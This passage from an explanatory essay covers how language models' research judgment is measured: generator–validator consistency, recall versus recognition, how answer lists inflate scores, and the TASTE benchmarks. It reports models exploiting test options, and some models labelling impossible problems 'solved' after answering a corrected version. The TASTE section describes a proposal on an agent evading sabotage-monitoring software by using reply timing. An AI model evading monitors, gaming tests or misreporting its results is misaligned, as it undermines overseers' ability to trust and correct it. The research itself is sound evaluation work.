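| Oganesson | 0.0002 | −3.70 | 0.95 | 1.28 |

The model mostly writes helium and xenon and approves both, so it looks almost perfectly consistent if we check only the answers it writes. Across all four candidates, the correlation between writing an answer and approving it is only 0.47, because of oganesson, a very heavy artificial element. The model confidently approves oganesson but is ten times more likely to write oxygen, which is wrong. Without oganesson, the correlation would be 0.93.

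For Gemma-2-2B, the real correlation was 0.76 on naming categories, as in the poodle example, and 0.58 on finding synonyms. Much of this correlation arises because the model can tell right answers from wrong ones in both roles. Among the right answers alone, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.33. This case is closer to that of a research team, which often has to choose among several reasonable experiments.

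RankAlign, also a training method, teaches the validator to rank answers in the same order as the generator. It raised the correlation between the two by an average of 0.32. On the synonym task, the correlation for Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but the model almost stopped favoring right answers when it wrote. A measure of how near the top of its list it placed them fell from 17.9 to 0.02 on a scale of 100.

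### Correcting for rare wording

A low correlation between generator and validator scores may not be a fault. A model asked what to call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart could answer "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction". A good validator should approve both, but nobody would expect a good generator to write both equally often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, argue that a generator's score mixes an answer's correctness with how common its wording is.

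They derive a correction by imagining a perfectly consistent answerer. When asked for a right answer, it never gives one that it believes to be wrong, and when asked for a wrong answer, it never gives one that it believes to be right. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the derivation uses three probabilities:

- *pV* is the probability the answerer gives to *y* being correct.
- *pG* is the probability that it writes *y* when asked for a right answer.
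- *pG′* is the probability that it writes *y* when asked for a wrong answer.

To write *y* as a right answer, the answerer has to believe that *y* is right and then pick it from all the answers it believes to be right. If *a* is the average chance of that pick, *pG* = *pV* · *a*. By the same reasoning, *pG′* = (1 − *pV*) · *b*, where *b* is the average chance of picking *y* from the answers it believes to be wrong. Dividing one equation by the other gives

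*pV* / (1 − *pV*) = (*pG* / *pG′*) · (*b* / *a*).

A common expression is an easy pick in either case, so *a* and *b* should both be high, and for a rare expression both should be low. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore treat *b*/*a* as roughly 1, though they can't measure it. Taking logarithms and dropping that term leaves their adjusted generator score:

*s*(*y*|*x*) = log *pG*(*y*|*x*) − log *pG′*(*y*|*x*).

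In the noble gas example, suppose that when asked for a wrong answer, the model writes helium with probability 0.004, xenon with 0.0005, oxygen with 0.2 and oganesson with 0.00001. The adjusted scores are then 2.00, 2.00, −2.00 and 1.30. Oganesson now scores well above oxygen, because the model rarely writes it as a wrong answer either. The correlation with the validator's scores rises from 0.47 to more than 0.99.

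The correction works much less cleanly on real models than in the invented example. For a Gemma model, it raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.48 on naming members of a category, from 0.16 to 0.25 on following detailed instructions, and from 0.34 to 0.39 on writing Python code. A version that needs less compute, which subtracts the log-probability of the text with no question in front of it, raised the correlation on instructions to 0.44 but lowered it on code to 0.22. Rare wording therefore seems to explain some of the disagreement but leave much of it unexplained.

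Rodriguez and colleagues also trained models to make the adjusted score match the validator more closely. On code, this raised the correlation to 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method, without making the validator less accurate. However, they tested how models ranked fixed sets of answers and did not show that a model's own first answer improved. A system that works alone depends on the answers it writes, so better ranking would help it only if it also wrote good answers.

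### Good answers that a model seldom writes

Some research ideas may be like oganesson, in that a model might approve an unusual experiment when shown one but almost never propose it, because few papers describe anything similar. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested research ideas. If it is right, a model would get credit on a forced-choice test for recognizing experiments that it would not think of alone. An idea that the model writes with probability 0.0002 has about an 18% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts.

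The comparison is weaker than it looks, because "oganesson" is a rare word for a correct answer found in any chemistry reference, whereas an unusual experiment may be a rare idea however it is worded. Many unusual experiments are also rare because they are bad. The correction only removes a penalty for rarity, so it gives no evidence that an idea is good.

The most direct evidence that a model can encode good answers it doesn't give comes from factual questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong answer the model had written, even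 though the model had never written the right one.

Unlike a forced-choice test, that classifier read the model's internal activity and was trained on about 2,000 questions with known answers. Asking the models whether an answer was true revealed less knowledge. So the 9% shows that a model can hold information it never writes, but a forced-choice test might not reveal all of it.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the material. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while the ability to verify them faded more slowly. Davidson and colleagues compare this gap to the one between recall and recognition in people.

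A much larger model, GPT-5.4, showed the same gap on the scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013. It gave the correct score for 50% of the games. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If it had to choose between a correct score and an incorrect one, and guessed at random whenever it accepted both or neither, it would choose correctly about 84% of the time. Correcting for guessing lowers that to 68%, still well above the 50% it managed unaided. More reasoning before answering made no meaningful difference.

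*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) offers a reason for such gaps. A forced choice requires less precise probabilities than writing an answer does. To choose helium over oxygen, a model only has to rank helium above oxygen, but to write "helium" it has to rank it above everything else it could say.

### Writing what it cannot judge

Models can also write good answers but judge them badly. Peter West and colleagues proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) that this is characteristic of generative AI. People generally have to understand a subject before they can produce expert work in it. A model trains directly on expert work, so it may learn to produce similar work without understanding the subject.

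"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common sense. On 10 of them, at least one of the models was better than people at writing a response but worse at selecting the right one from a list. The models did not necessarily select less accurately than they wrote, because each ability was measured against people's. In similar tests with images, models were better at selecting than at generating.

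How often a model chose correctly depended heavily on the wrong options. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 picked the correct summary every time when the others were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy fell much less. As in the memory experiments, only the wrong options had changed, and here that could make the same model look either better or worse at judging than at writing.

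In 2023, GPT-4 sometimes answered a question correctly and then marked the same answer wrong, as *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues found the problem in newer models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When they had a definition right, they still failed 40% of the time to write an example that met certain conditions, and they misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were given.

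The models' raw error rate was lower for classification than for writing. When Mancoridis and colleagues rescaled the classification errors so that guessing counted as complete failure, the classification error rate rose to 55%, higher than the 40% for writing.

In another test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later classified it. GPT-4o contradicted itself on about 32% of its own examples, and o3-mini on fewer than 2%. The most consistent models were not the most reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest errors of the seven models in writing and editing examples, though it contradicted itself almost as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself but failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

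*Hard2Verify* (2025) suggests the opposite. It had models solve difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then check their own solutions, while human annotators decided which steps were correct. The models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is some evidence that checking was easier, but when most of the steps are wrong, a model could get the same result by rejecting every step.

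In 2026, a model's ability to write answers could still differ from its ability to judge them, though the best models did both well. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems in which one changed detail made the stated situation impossible. In one problem, the end of a beam was said to have moved down, although the other data meant that it must have lifted. The models had to finish with "solved" or "cannot solve", and received no warning that a problem might be flawed.

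Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Among the weaker models, the number of sound problems a model solved was a poor predictor of how many impossible ones it rejected. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 sound problems and rejected 28 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7.

Three other recent Claude models together failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times, though they pointed out the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 of those replies, they then answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved", so the final status alone would not show that they had noticed the flaw. When Yang and Wang changed the wording to offer "flawed" as the alternative to "solved" and ask for a reason, three of four models rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the sound ones.

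A forced-choice test that records only a letter could miss a system's judgment in the same way. The system might write that both experiments rest on a faulty scoring script, then choose one because the format requires it. It would get no credit for noticing the faulty script, its most useful observation, because the test scores only the choice.

### Consistent models that repeat mistakes

If a model has to check its own work, it may seem sensible to pick one whose judgments match what it writes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether such models are also more reliable. They had 10 frontier models write something to fit a description, then measured how often each model later agreed that what it had written fit, across 491 concepts and 12 kinds of test.

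In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve its own version. In another, it gives an example of a concept and lists the example's properties. Gemini 2.5 chose the six-yard line on a soccer field and listed properties that included being clearly marked and strategically important, but then answered that the line did not have all of them.

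Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected the scores for chance with the same formula as in the first section. Consistency varied a lot from test to test, averaging 0.89 when models gave one valid example of a concept and 0.60 when they listed several.

They then examined mistakes that AI models had made on medical cases and that physicians had confirmed. For each model and medical concept, they measured how often the model repeated those mistakes. The more self-consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for performance on medical exam questions. They estimated that a model whose consistency is 0.1 higher has about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

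The evidence is weaker than the 440 combinations of model and concept suggest, because the relationship holds only between models. A given model was no more likely to repeat mistakes on the concepts where it was more consistent. The comparison therefore rests on ten models, which differ in many other ways. With that taken into account, the result is only moderately significant (*p* = 0.036).

The study measured whether consistent models repeat known mistakes, not whether they catch fewer mistakes when they review their work. Catching fewer mistakes may still be part of the explanation. Some models may tend to say yes, which would raise their scores on tests that ask a model to confirm what it wrote, and would also make them poor reviewers. Mancoridis and Hitzig say they could not fully separate this tendency from real consistency.

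One test, in which a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges its own work, contributed much more to the result than the others. Without it, the relationship was much weaker. The researchers point to a similar failure in triage, where models gave broadly correct advice but left out the warning signs that should send a patient to a hospital. Research proposals often fail this way too, with a sensible idea but a missing control experiment. If a lenient model writes such a proposal, its own approval is very weak evidence that the proposal is sound.

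### From checkable answers to research proposals

A system can write poor research ideas and always approve them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training language models to be more consistent, but concede that a model could satisfy a consistency measure with useless output, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They would also reward models for being helpful and specific. A research agent that always proposed repeating the last experiment with slightly more data, and always rated that proposal highest, would pass every consistency test described here.

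Some disagreement can also be useful. Suppose a system writes a hundred proposals and picks the one it rates highest. If its ratings follow its writing probabilities exactly, it will pick its most typical proposal, which it would probably have written first anyway. Writing the other 99 helps only if its ratings sometimes differ from those probabilities and are right when they do. The two abilities may also respond differently to training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems did not make it correspondingly better at checking its solutions, but training it only to check them also made it better at solving problems.

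Most of the tasks in these studies have short, checkable answers, and even the longer answers are easy to mark. A Python function can be run against its tests, and an email can be checked for the ten placeholders that the instructions asked for. The frequency correction assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. But one research proposal can be somewhat better than another, and it may not be clear whether a proposal was worth pursuing until somebody has worked on it for weeks.

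Davidson and colleagues separate three kinds of gap between writing and verifying. With facts, recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. With computation, checking a solution can take far less work than finding one, as with a completed sudoku. With matters of taste, people recognize great writing that they could never produce, but nobody can measure its quality objectively. Research taste draws on all three. Whether someone has already run an experiment is a matter of fact, and spotting an error in its design can be like checking a calculation. But there is no quick way to check a prediction of how much researchers would learn from the experiment. The main reason to expect a model to judge better than it writes is therefore weakest for these predictions, which are the most important part of research taste.

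It is also hard to estimate how likely a model is to propose a given research idea. If each word of a 300-word proposal has a probability of 0.3, the exact text has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵⁷, whether the idea is brilliant or routine. The same idea can be worded in countless ways, so the relevant probability is that of all those wordings combined. An evaluator could estimate it by having a system write several hundred proposals for one problem and counting how many contain the idea, then separately asking the system to rate that idea against others. If the idea had a high rating and a count of zero, and an experiment showed that it deserved the rating, the system would have recognized a good idea that it rarely or never proposes.

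## How a supplied list helps the chooser, and how to measure the help

A system that picks an idea from a list but would never propose it may have judged the idea well, or the list may have made the choice easy. Correcting for guessing removes only one advantage of a list. The options also contain information about the problem, some of which the evaluator did not mean to reveal. An evaluator can measure how much this information helps by giving a system the same decision points with and without options.

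### What a list gives away

In the first section's example, a team whose model has scored badly on a benchmark can read fifty failed answers by hand or retrain a small copy of the model. Offering these two options implies that at least one of them is worth doing. A system that sees a flaw in the retraining run can therefore choose to read the answers without seeing any merit in doing so. If it had to come up with its own options, it would have to consider that all its ideas so far might be poor.

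*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 language models on questions from 15 benchmarks in several formats. In one format, a statement that no other option was correct sometimes replaced the right answer. Most models' scores fell by 2 to 15 percentage points, so they had probably been relying partly on the right answer being listed.

A list also shortens the search. A low benchmark score could come from the training data, the training settings, a faulty chip, the scoring script or dozens of other causes, but a two-option question leaves only two to consider. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, five models had to say when the first customer testimonial began in a ten-minute recording. When they could choose from four times, all five picked the right one, 08:12. Without the list, their answers ranged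 from 01:14 to 08:44, and none was close enough to count as correct. Each of these answers was nearer to one of the wrong options than to 08:12, so the models can't simply have picked the options closest to their unaided answers. They seem to have used the listed times as places to check in the recording.

Models sometimes pick the option closest to their own answer. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) saw models calculate a wrong value, state that it was not on the list, and choose the nearest one that was. In research, a vague suspicion that something is wrong with the scoring would be enough to choose the hand check but not to design it. Picking the closest option is probably not the main way that lists help, though. Raman and colleagues found it in only about 23% of the questions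 that a reasoning model (one trained to reason at length before it answers) got right with options and wrong without them.

A system can also eliminate weak options for reasons that have little to do with the good one. If the team has two days and three of the four listed experiments need a week, a system can choose the fourth without understanding what it would show. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain from elimination. They combined the options from five four-option questions about the same passage into one list of 20, and models had to match each question with its answer. A model that recognizes the right answers should do equally well on both versions, but one that had been rejecting three weak options now has many more plausible ones to reject.

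On a reading test called QuALITY, the strongest model lost 3 points and the weakest lost 24, falling from 70% to 47%. Some of that loss comes from fewer lucky guesses, because the longer list lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to about 5%. Correcting both scores for guessing reduces the weakest model's loss to about 17 points. The length of the list doesn't seem to explain the rest. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as on the original test.

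Comparing options can show which feature matters. Suppose one option is to check fifty failed answers by hand, and the other is to check the same fifty plus fifty passed ones. A system that would never have thought of reading the passed answers now only has to decide whether they are worth the extra time. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found that models could sometimes work out a hidden question from its options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, found that the best of 12 models could reconstruct about a quarter of hidden medical exam questions this way, although the questions are public and the models may have remembered some of them. The other options on a list can also change how two options compare. In *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), adding options to a list helped the right answer against a given wrong one.

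The wording of the options can reveal the answer. An evaluator who knows that the hand check was the right choice may describe it in detail and the retraining run in one vague line.

An option written with hindsight can also include knowledge that nobody had at the time. Suppose the team later discovers that the scoring script rejects any answer that ends with a period. An evaluator who turns the episode into a test question might then offer the option "check whether the scoring script rejects answers that end with a period". Almost anyone would choose that specific check over a retraining run, but nobody on the team could have been expected to propose it that day. Making the two options equally long and detailed wouldn't solve this, because the idea itself reveals the answer. The evaluator has to write the options using only what the team knew when it made the decision, or use options that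 people wrote down at the time.

### Choosing without seeing the question

Evaluators can check how much the options give away by hiding the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten. After correcting for guessing, these scores are 19% and 34%, so the harder version gave away more. GPT-4 Turbo had written the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues found the same pattern in other tests with model-written options. Evaluators of research taste may well want a model to write their weaker options, which could give away the answer in the same way.

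Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone may still leave many that a better model can answer that way. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each set of four options in eight random orders without the question, and Ovcharov removed the sets on which it was right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20%, below the chance level of 25%. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on them, also from the options alone.

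The options in the Ukrainian examination are complete statements of law, so a model can often tell which one is true without seeing the question. Ovcharov found no such problem in another legal test, whose options only referred to numbered statements in the question. Research options are more like the Ukrainian ones, because an option such as "read fifty failed answers" makes sense on its own.

A system that chooses correctly without seeing the question may be applying a rule of thumb, such as that checks needing few resources usually come before those needing more. This rule is a legitimate part of research taste, but applying it isn't evidence that the system based its choice on the details of this particular project.

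A high score without the question also doesn't prove that a model uses the same shortcut when it can see the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 models on 820 questions designed to reveal this shortcut and found no sign that the models used it. That result predates most reasoning models, which Raman and colleagues found to be better than other models at exploiting the options. In research, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that beat human experts at predicting which ideas would work better, but its developers could not rule out that it relied on irrelevant features of the descriptions.

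### When a list makes the choice worse

A persuasive wrong option can draw a system away from an answer it would have given unaided. On one question in *LongAudioSpan*, all five models summarized a recording correctly in their own words, but none picked the correct summary from a list, and four chose a more dramatic one. The retraining run could mislead in the same way because it sounds more scientific than reading fifty answers.

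Language models may be especially likely to choose weak options that sound original. *HindSight* (2026) scored 200 AI-written research ideas by how well they anticipated later papers. Ideas from a system that could look up the literature scored 2.5 times as high as ideas from one that couldn't, but a model acting as judge did not rate the two sets differently. Ideas the judge considered more novel tended to score lower. This may be partly because the scoring method gives no credit to good ideas that nobody pursued.

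Some models also tend to pick the same position on the list. In Ovcharov's blind test, Llama 3.1 8B answered A to 92% of the questions and scored 29%. It looked slightly better than chance only because A was the right answer more often than the other letters. An evaluator can remove this effect by putting the right answer in each position in turn and averaging the results. If a model picks the four positions with probabilities *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* regardless of content, its accuracy is *a* when the right answer is first, *b* when it is second, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so the average accuracy is 25% whichever positions the model picks most, and anything above that must come from the content.

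With two options, a preference for the first will cancel out if the better option comes first half the time, but it still adds noise. A system with good judgment and a strong preference for the first option would look worse at choosing than it is.

A list can also leave out a better idea than any it contains. Someone facing the poor benchmark score might think of running the team's previous model through the same script, which takes an hour. If the old model's score has dropped too, the script is probably at fault. In a forced choice between the hand check and the retraining run, a system with this idea can't propose it, and the test doesn't record that the system had it.

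Asking models to say when no option is good enough solves only part of the problem. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gave models mathematics questions with no valid option, warned them that this could happen and deducted a point for choosing anyway. GPT-5-mini still chose an option 14% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 31%. When Eltahir and colleagues removed right answers from their combined lists and allowed "none" as a reply, seven of eight open-weight models still chose an option on at least 87% of the affected questions. Printing "none of these" as an option on the ordinary questions made every model better at detecting when the right answer was missing, but it also made 10 of 11 models reject more questions that had a right answer. An evaluator who adds "neither" as an option to a research question therefore partly measures how readily a system chooses it.

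Lists seem to help more often than they hurt. *LongAudioSpan* sorted the answers of its five strongest models by whether they were clearly right or clearly wrong with and without options. About 19% were right only with options, and 6% were right only without them. Another 21% were right in both formats, 15% were wrong in both, and the rest were only partly right. Lucky guesses account for some of the 19%, so the real ratio of help to harm is probably lower than three to one.

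### The same questions with and without options

Several groups have given language models the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (2024) found that accuracy was about 25% lower on average when models had to write their own answers. The gap is still large for newer models.

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions, and a separate model judged whether each written answer matched the right one. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) did the same with questions about that day's news, using six chatbots that could search the web. Ran and colleagues used 670 calculation problems in atmospheric science. Models either chose from four values or wrote a program to compute the answer, and a computed answer counted as right if it was within 20% of the correct value.

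| Questions and models | Options | With options | Corrected for guessing | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams, 12 models (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | 4 | 82.3% | 76.4% | 50.9% |
| News, six chatbots (Suzgun and colleagues) | 5 | 86.9% | 83.6% | 70–71% |
| Atmospheric science, Gemini 3.1 Pro (Ran and colleagues) | 4 | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% |
| Atmospheric science, GPT-5.5 (Ran and colleagues) | 4 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% |

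Guessing explains only a small part of the drop. On the medical questions, it accounts for about 6 of the 31 points.

Some of the remaining gap comes from questions that are unfair without their options, rather than from help the list gives. For example, "Which of these is the best treatment?" may have one right answer among four options but several reasonable answers when no list is supplied. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single right answer, which meant discarding more than half. Models still scored over 20% lower without options on the remaining questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wrong answer keys also exaggerate the gap. A model that calculates the correct answer will be marked wrong, but one that has to choose from a list may pick the keyed value anyway. After Ran and colleagues removed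 faulty keys, the gap between corrected choice scores and scores for computed answers shrank from 20–39 points to 12–27.

A few models do better without options. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), which tested models on questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 39% on one benchmark when it answered freely, 8 points more than with options. On another benchmark, the same model scored 34 points lower without options.

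Results also differ on which models gain most from a list. In the news questions, weaker models gained more, and the ranking of the six chatbots stayed the same. In Chandak and colleagues' tests, rankings changed noticeably. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that larger models led smaller ones from the same companies by 10.1 points with options and by 13.4 without. Guessing alone would produce this difference, because a 10.1-point lead on four-option questions becomes 13.5 points when corrected for guessing. The rest of the list's help must have gone to large and small models about equally. Raman and colleagues found the opposite of the news result. Most of the largest gains were among the largest models, which scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without.

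How much the options help also depends on when they appear. Raman and colleagues had some models work out an answer first, then see the options and immediately choose a letter. In this setup, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well the models answered unaided. Models gained much more from the options when they could reason about them. A test of research taste could likewise ask a system to think about the decision point before it sees the candidate experiments. The list would still rule out most possible answers, but the system would have less opportunity to work backward from it.

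### A paired test of research taste

Research decisions rarely have one right answer, so an evaluator has to compare the quality of experiments instead of checking whether a proposal matches an answer key. A paired test could work as follows:

1. The evaluator collects decision points from projects that nobody has published, along with everything each team knew at the time. Each point has two supplied options, and the evaluator establishes which is better, ideally by running both.
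2. In the choice condition, the system reads the background and picks one of the two options. Across the test, the better option comes first half the time.
3. In the proposal condition, the system reads the same background in a new conversation and proposes one experiment without seeing any options. It has the same budget as the supplied experiments, since otherwise it could beat them just by asking for more computing.
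4. An editor rewrites the proposals and the supplied options in the same style and at the same length. Graders who don't know which is which then rate them all.
5. In the own-proposal condition, the system sees its rewritten proposal alongside the two supplied options, again in a new conversation and in random order. It picks one of the three.

The decision points should be unpublished because memory can distort the comparison. Models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study did better on the questions they could reconstruct, which they were more likely to have seen before. The difference was 7 points with answer options and 14.5 points without. If the same is true of research, having read about a project will help a system more when it proposes options than when it chooses from a list, and the list will look less helpful than it is.

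The questions also need to make sense without their options. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026) reworded 172 of the 1,000 questions in one audio test because they contained phrases such as "which of the following". A subtler problem is that a research question such as "which experiment would better separate the two explanations?" reveals that there are two explanations. This hint would also help a system that has to propose an experiment without seeing any options.

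Grading is the weakest part of the design. Chandak and colleagues found that leading models graded written answers poorly without a reference answer, and that more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. Lenient graders would credit too many proposals, making the list seem less useful than it is. Running the proposed experiments would be more reliable but cost far more, so an evaluator might run a random sample to check the graders.

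The own-proposal condition helps explain a gap between the first two conditions. If a system proposes a poor experiment but switches to the better supplied option, it can judge experiments but had not thought of the better one. If it sticks with its own poor proposal, offering it a better idea would not help. If its proposal is better than both supplied options and it picks that proposal, this shows that the ordinary forced choice was excluding the best answer.

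A system may also favor its own ideas because they fit the way it thinks, even after an editor has reworded them. To detect this, the evaluator can repeat the condition with a proposal of similar quality from another system. If the system picks its own proposals much more often than the other system's, it is probably biased toward them. Adding a proposal as a third option lowers the chance level from 50% to 33%, so the raw scores in the choice and own-proposal conditions are not comparable.

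### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator runs the first two conditions on 200 decision points. The system picks the better option on 140 (70%), and graders find that 50 of its unaided proposals (25%) match or beat the better supplied option.

| | Proposal matches or beats the better option | Proposal falls short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better option | 44 | 96 | 140 |
| Picks the weaker option | 6 | 54 | 60 |
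| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The system scores 70% when choosing from a list and 25% when unaided, a gap of 45 points. Applying the first section's correction for guessing to the 70% gives (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 40%. This corrected score still overstates the system's unaided performance by 15 points, and the other 30 points of the gap are due to luck.

Penalizing wrong answers gives the same result. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring rules, describes negative marking, which gives 1 point for a right answer and takes away 1/(*n* − 1) for a wrong one, where *n* is the number of options. A blind guess is then worth nothing on average. With two options the penalty is a full point, so the system scores 140 − 60 = 80 out of 200, or 40%. Raman and colleagues use a closely related measure of how much a model exploits the options:

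*E* = (*A*(MC) − 1/*k*) − *A*(FT) · (*k* − 1)/*k*.

Here *A*(MC) is accuracy with options, *A*(FT) is accuracy without them, and *k* is the number of options. In the example, *E* is 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5 points. Dividing *E* by (*k* − 1)/*k* always gives the corrected score minus the unaided score, which here is 15 points again.

On the six points in the bottom left of the table, the system proposed something at least as good as the better option but picked the weaker one from the list. A lure may have misled it, or its good proposal may have been a fluke. These cases don't show in the net figure of 15 points, which subtracts them from the many more in which the list helped.

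Besides dividing the decision points into known and guessed, the correction assumes that guesses are right half the time. If *g* is the share of guesses that are right, the formula becomes

*p* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*),

where *s* is the raw score and *p* the corrected one. The result is sensitive to *g*:

| When the system doesn't know | *g* | Corrected score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
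| Careful wording draws it toward the better option | 0.6 | 25% | 0 points |
| It guesses evenly | 0.5 | 40% | 15 points |
| A persuasive lure draws it toward the weaker option | 0.4 | 50% | 25 points |

The raw gap of 45 points and the system's unaided performance are the same in every row. The assumption only determines how much of the gap to attribute to luck and hints. An evaluator can roughly estimate *g* by hiding the background and showing only the options, although a system that scores 60% this way may be applying sensible rules of thumb.

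The correction also can't represent partial knowledge. A system that is 70% sure of its choice at every decision point, and right 70% of the time, gets the same corrected score, 40%, as one that is certain at 80 of 200 points and guesses at the rest. *Check The Scoreboard* describes rules that require a confidence level with each answer, which would distinguish these two systems.

The unaided score also depends on how accurately the graders give credit. If they overlook a fifth of the proposals that deserve credit, the true rate is 0.25/0.8, or about 31%, and the overstatement falls to about 9 points. If they instead give credit to a tenth of the proposals that don't deserve it, the true rate is about 17%, and the overstatement rises to about 23 points.

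Requiring a proposal to match the better option may also be too strict, particularly if that option was written with hindsight. A proposal that falls just short counts as a failure, even if it would be far more useful than the weaker option. Comparing average ratings avoids this problem. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, the better options average 8, the weaker ones 4 and the system's own proposals 5. If the system picks the better option 70% of the time, its choices average 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4, or 6.8. Even picking at random from the supplied options would average 6, which is higher than the average for the system's own proposals.

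Even 200 decision points give an imprecise answer. Correcting a two-option score for guessing doubles its random error as well as its distance from chance. If errors in the two conditions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point overstatement runs from about 1 to 29 points. Using the same decision points in both conditions should narrow the interval somewhat, because a decision that is easy in one condition will tend to be easy in the other.

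## Forced-choice tests of research judgment

The system in the invented example picked the better option 70% of the time. In 2026, two teams tested language models on real forced choices about research, and no model did that well overall. In one test, TASTE, a model compares two research proposals, and the right answer is the one an expert preferred. In the other, TASTE-BENCH, it compares two next steps in a project that an AI agent had already begun, and the right answer is the one that led to the better result.

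### Expert ratings of AI-written proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses proposals for AI safety research. One proposal concerns monitoring software that watches an AI agent for sabotage. An agent running inside this software can notice details that the software's designers leave out of their tests, such as how long each reply takes. The project would measure whether knowing these details helps the agent get an attack past the software.

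Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, as follows:

1. The researchers collected 93 proposals that people had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship program, which runs four-month projects. Opus 4.6 worked backward from each one to a question that might have prompted it. The researchers discarded the weak questions and added some of their own, which left 45.
2. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals for each question and graded them, keeping 20. An AI agent then picked three of the 20, favoring those that resembled the human proposals.
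3. Opus 4.6 rewrote each of the 135 remaining proposals ten times, and a model picked the best version.

This filtering probably makes the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 had already removed the proposals it rated as weak, so it may be unable to detect many of the remaining differences in quality. It scored 45% on the finished test, slightly worse than guessing.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them individually rated the three proposals for each question, which took about 18 minutes. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about 12 minutes and revised their scores.

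Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. Afterward, agreement was 49%, so discussion didn't help overall. It did seem to help when a researcher reported strong confidence. In those cases, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the partners had probably learned something from each other. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, which careful reading can't settle.

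Baig and colleagues built the test from pairs of proposals that the same researcher, when strongly confident, had scored at least two points apart after discussion. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. One researcher's scores determined the right answer for 38 of the 92, so a model's score depends heavily on how well its choices match that person's taste.

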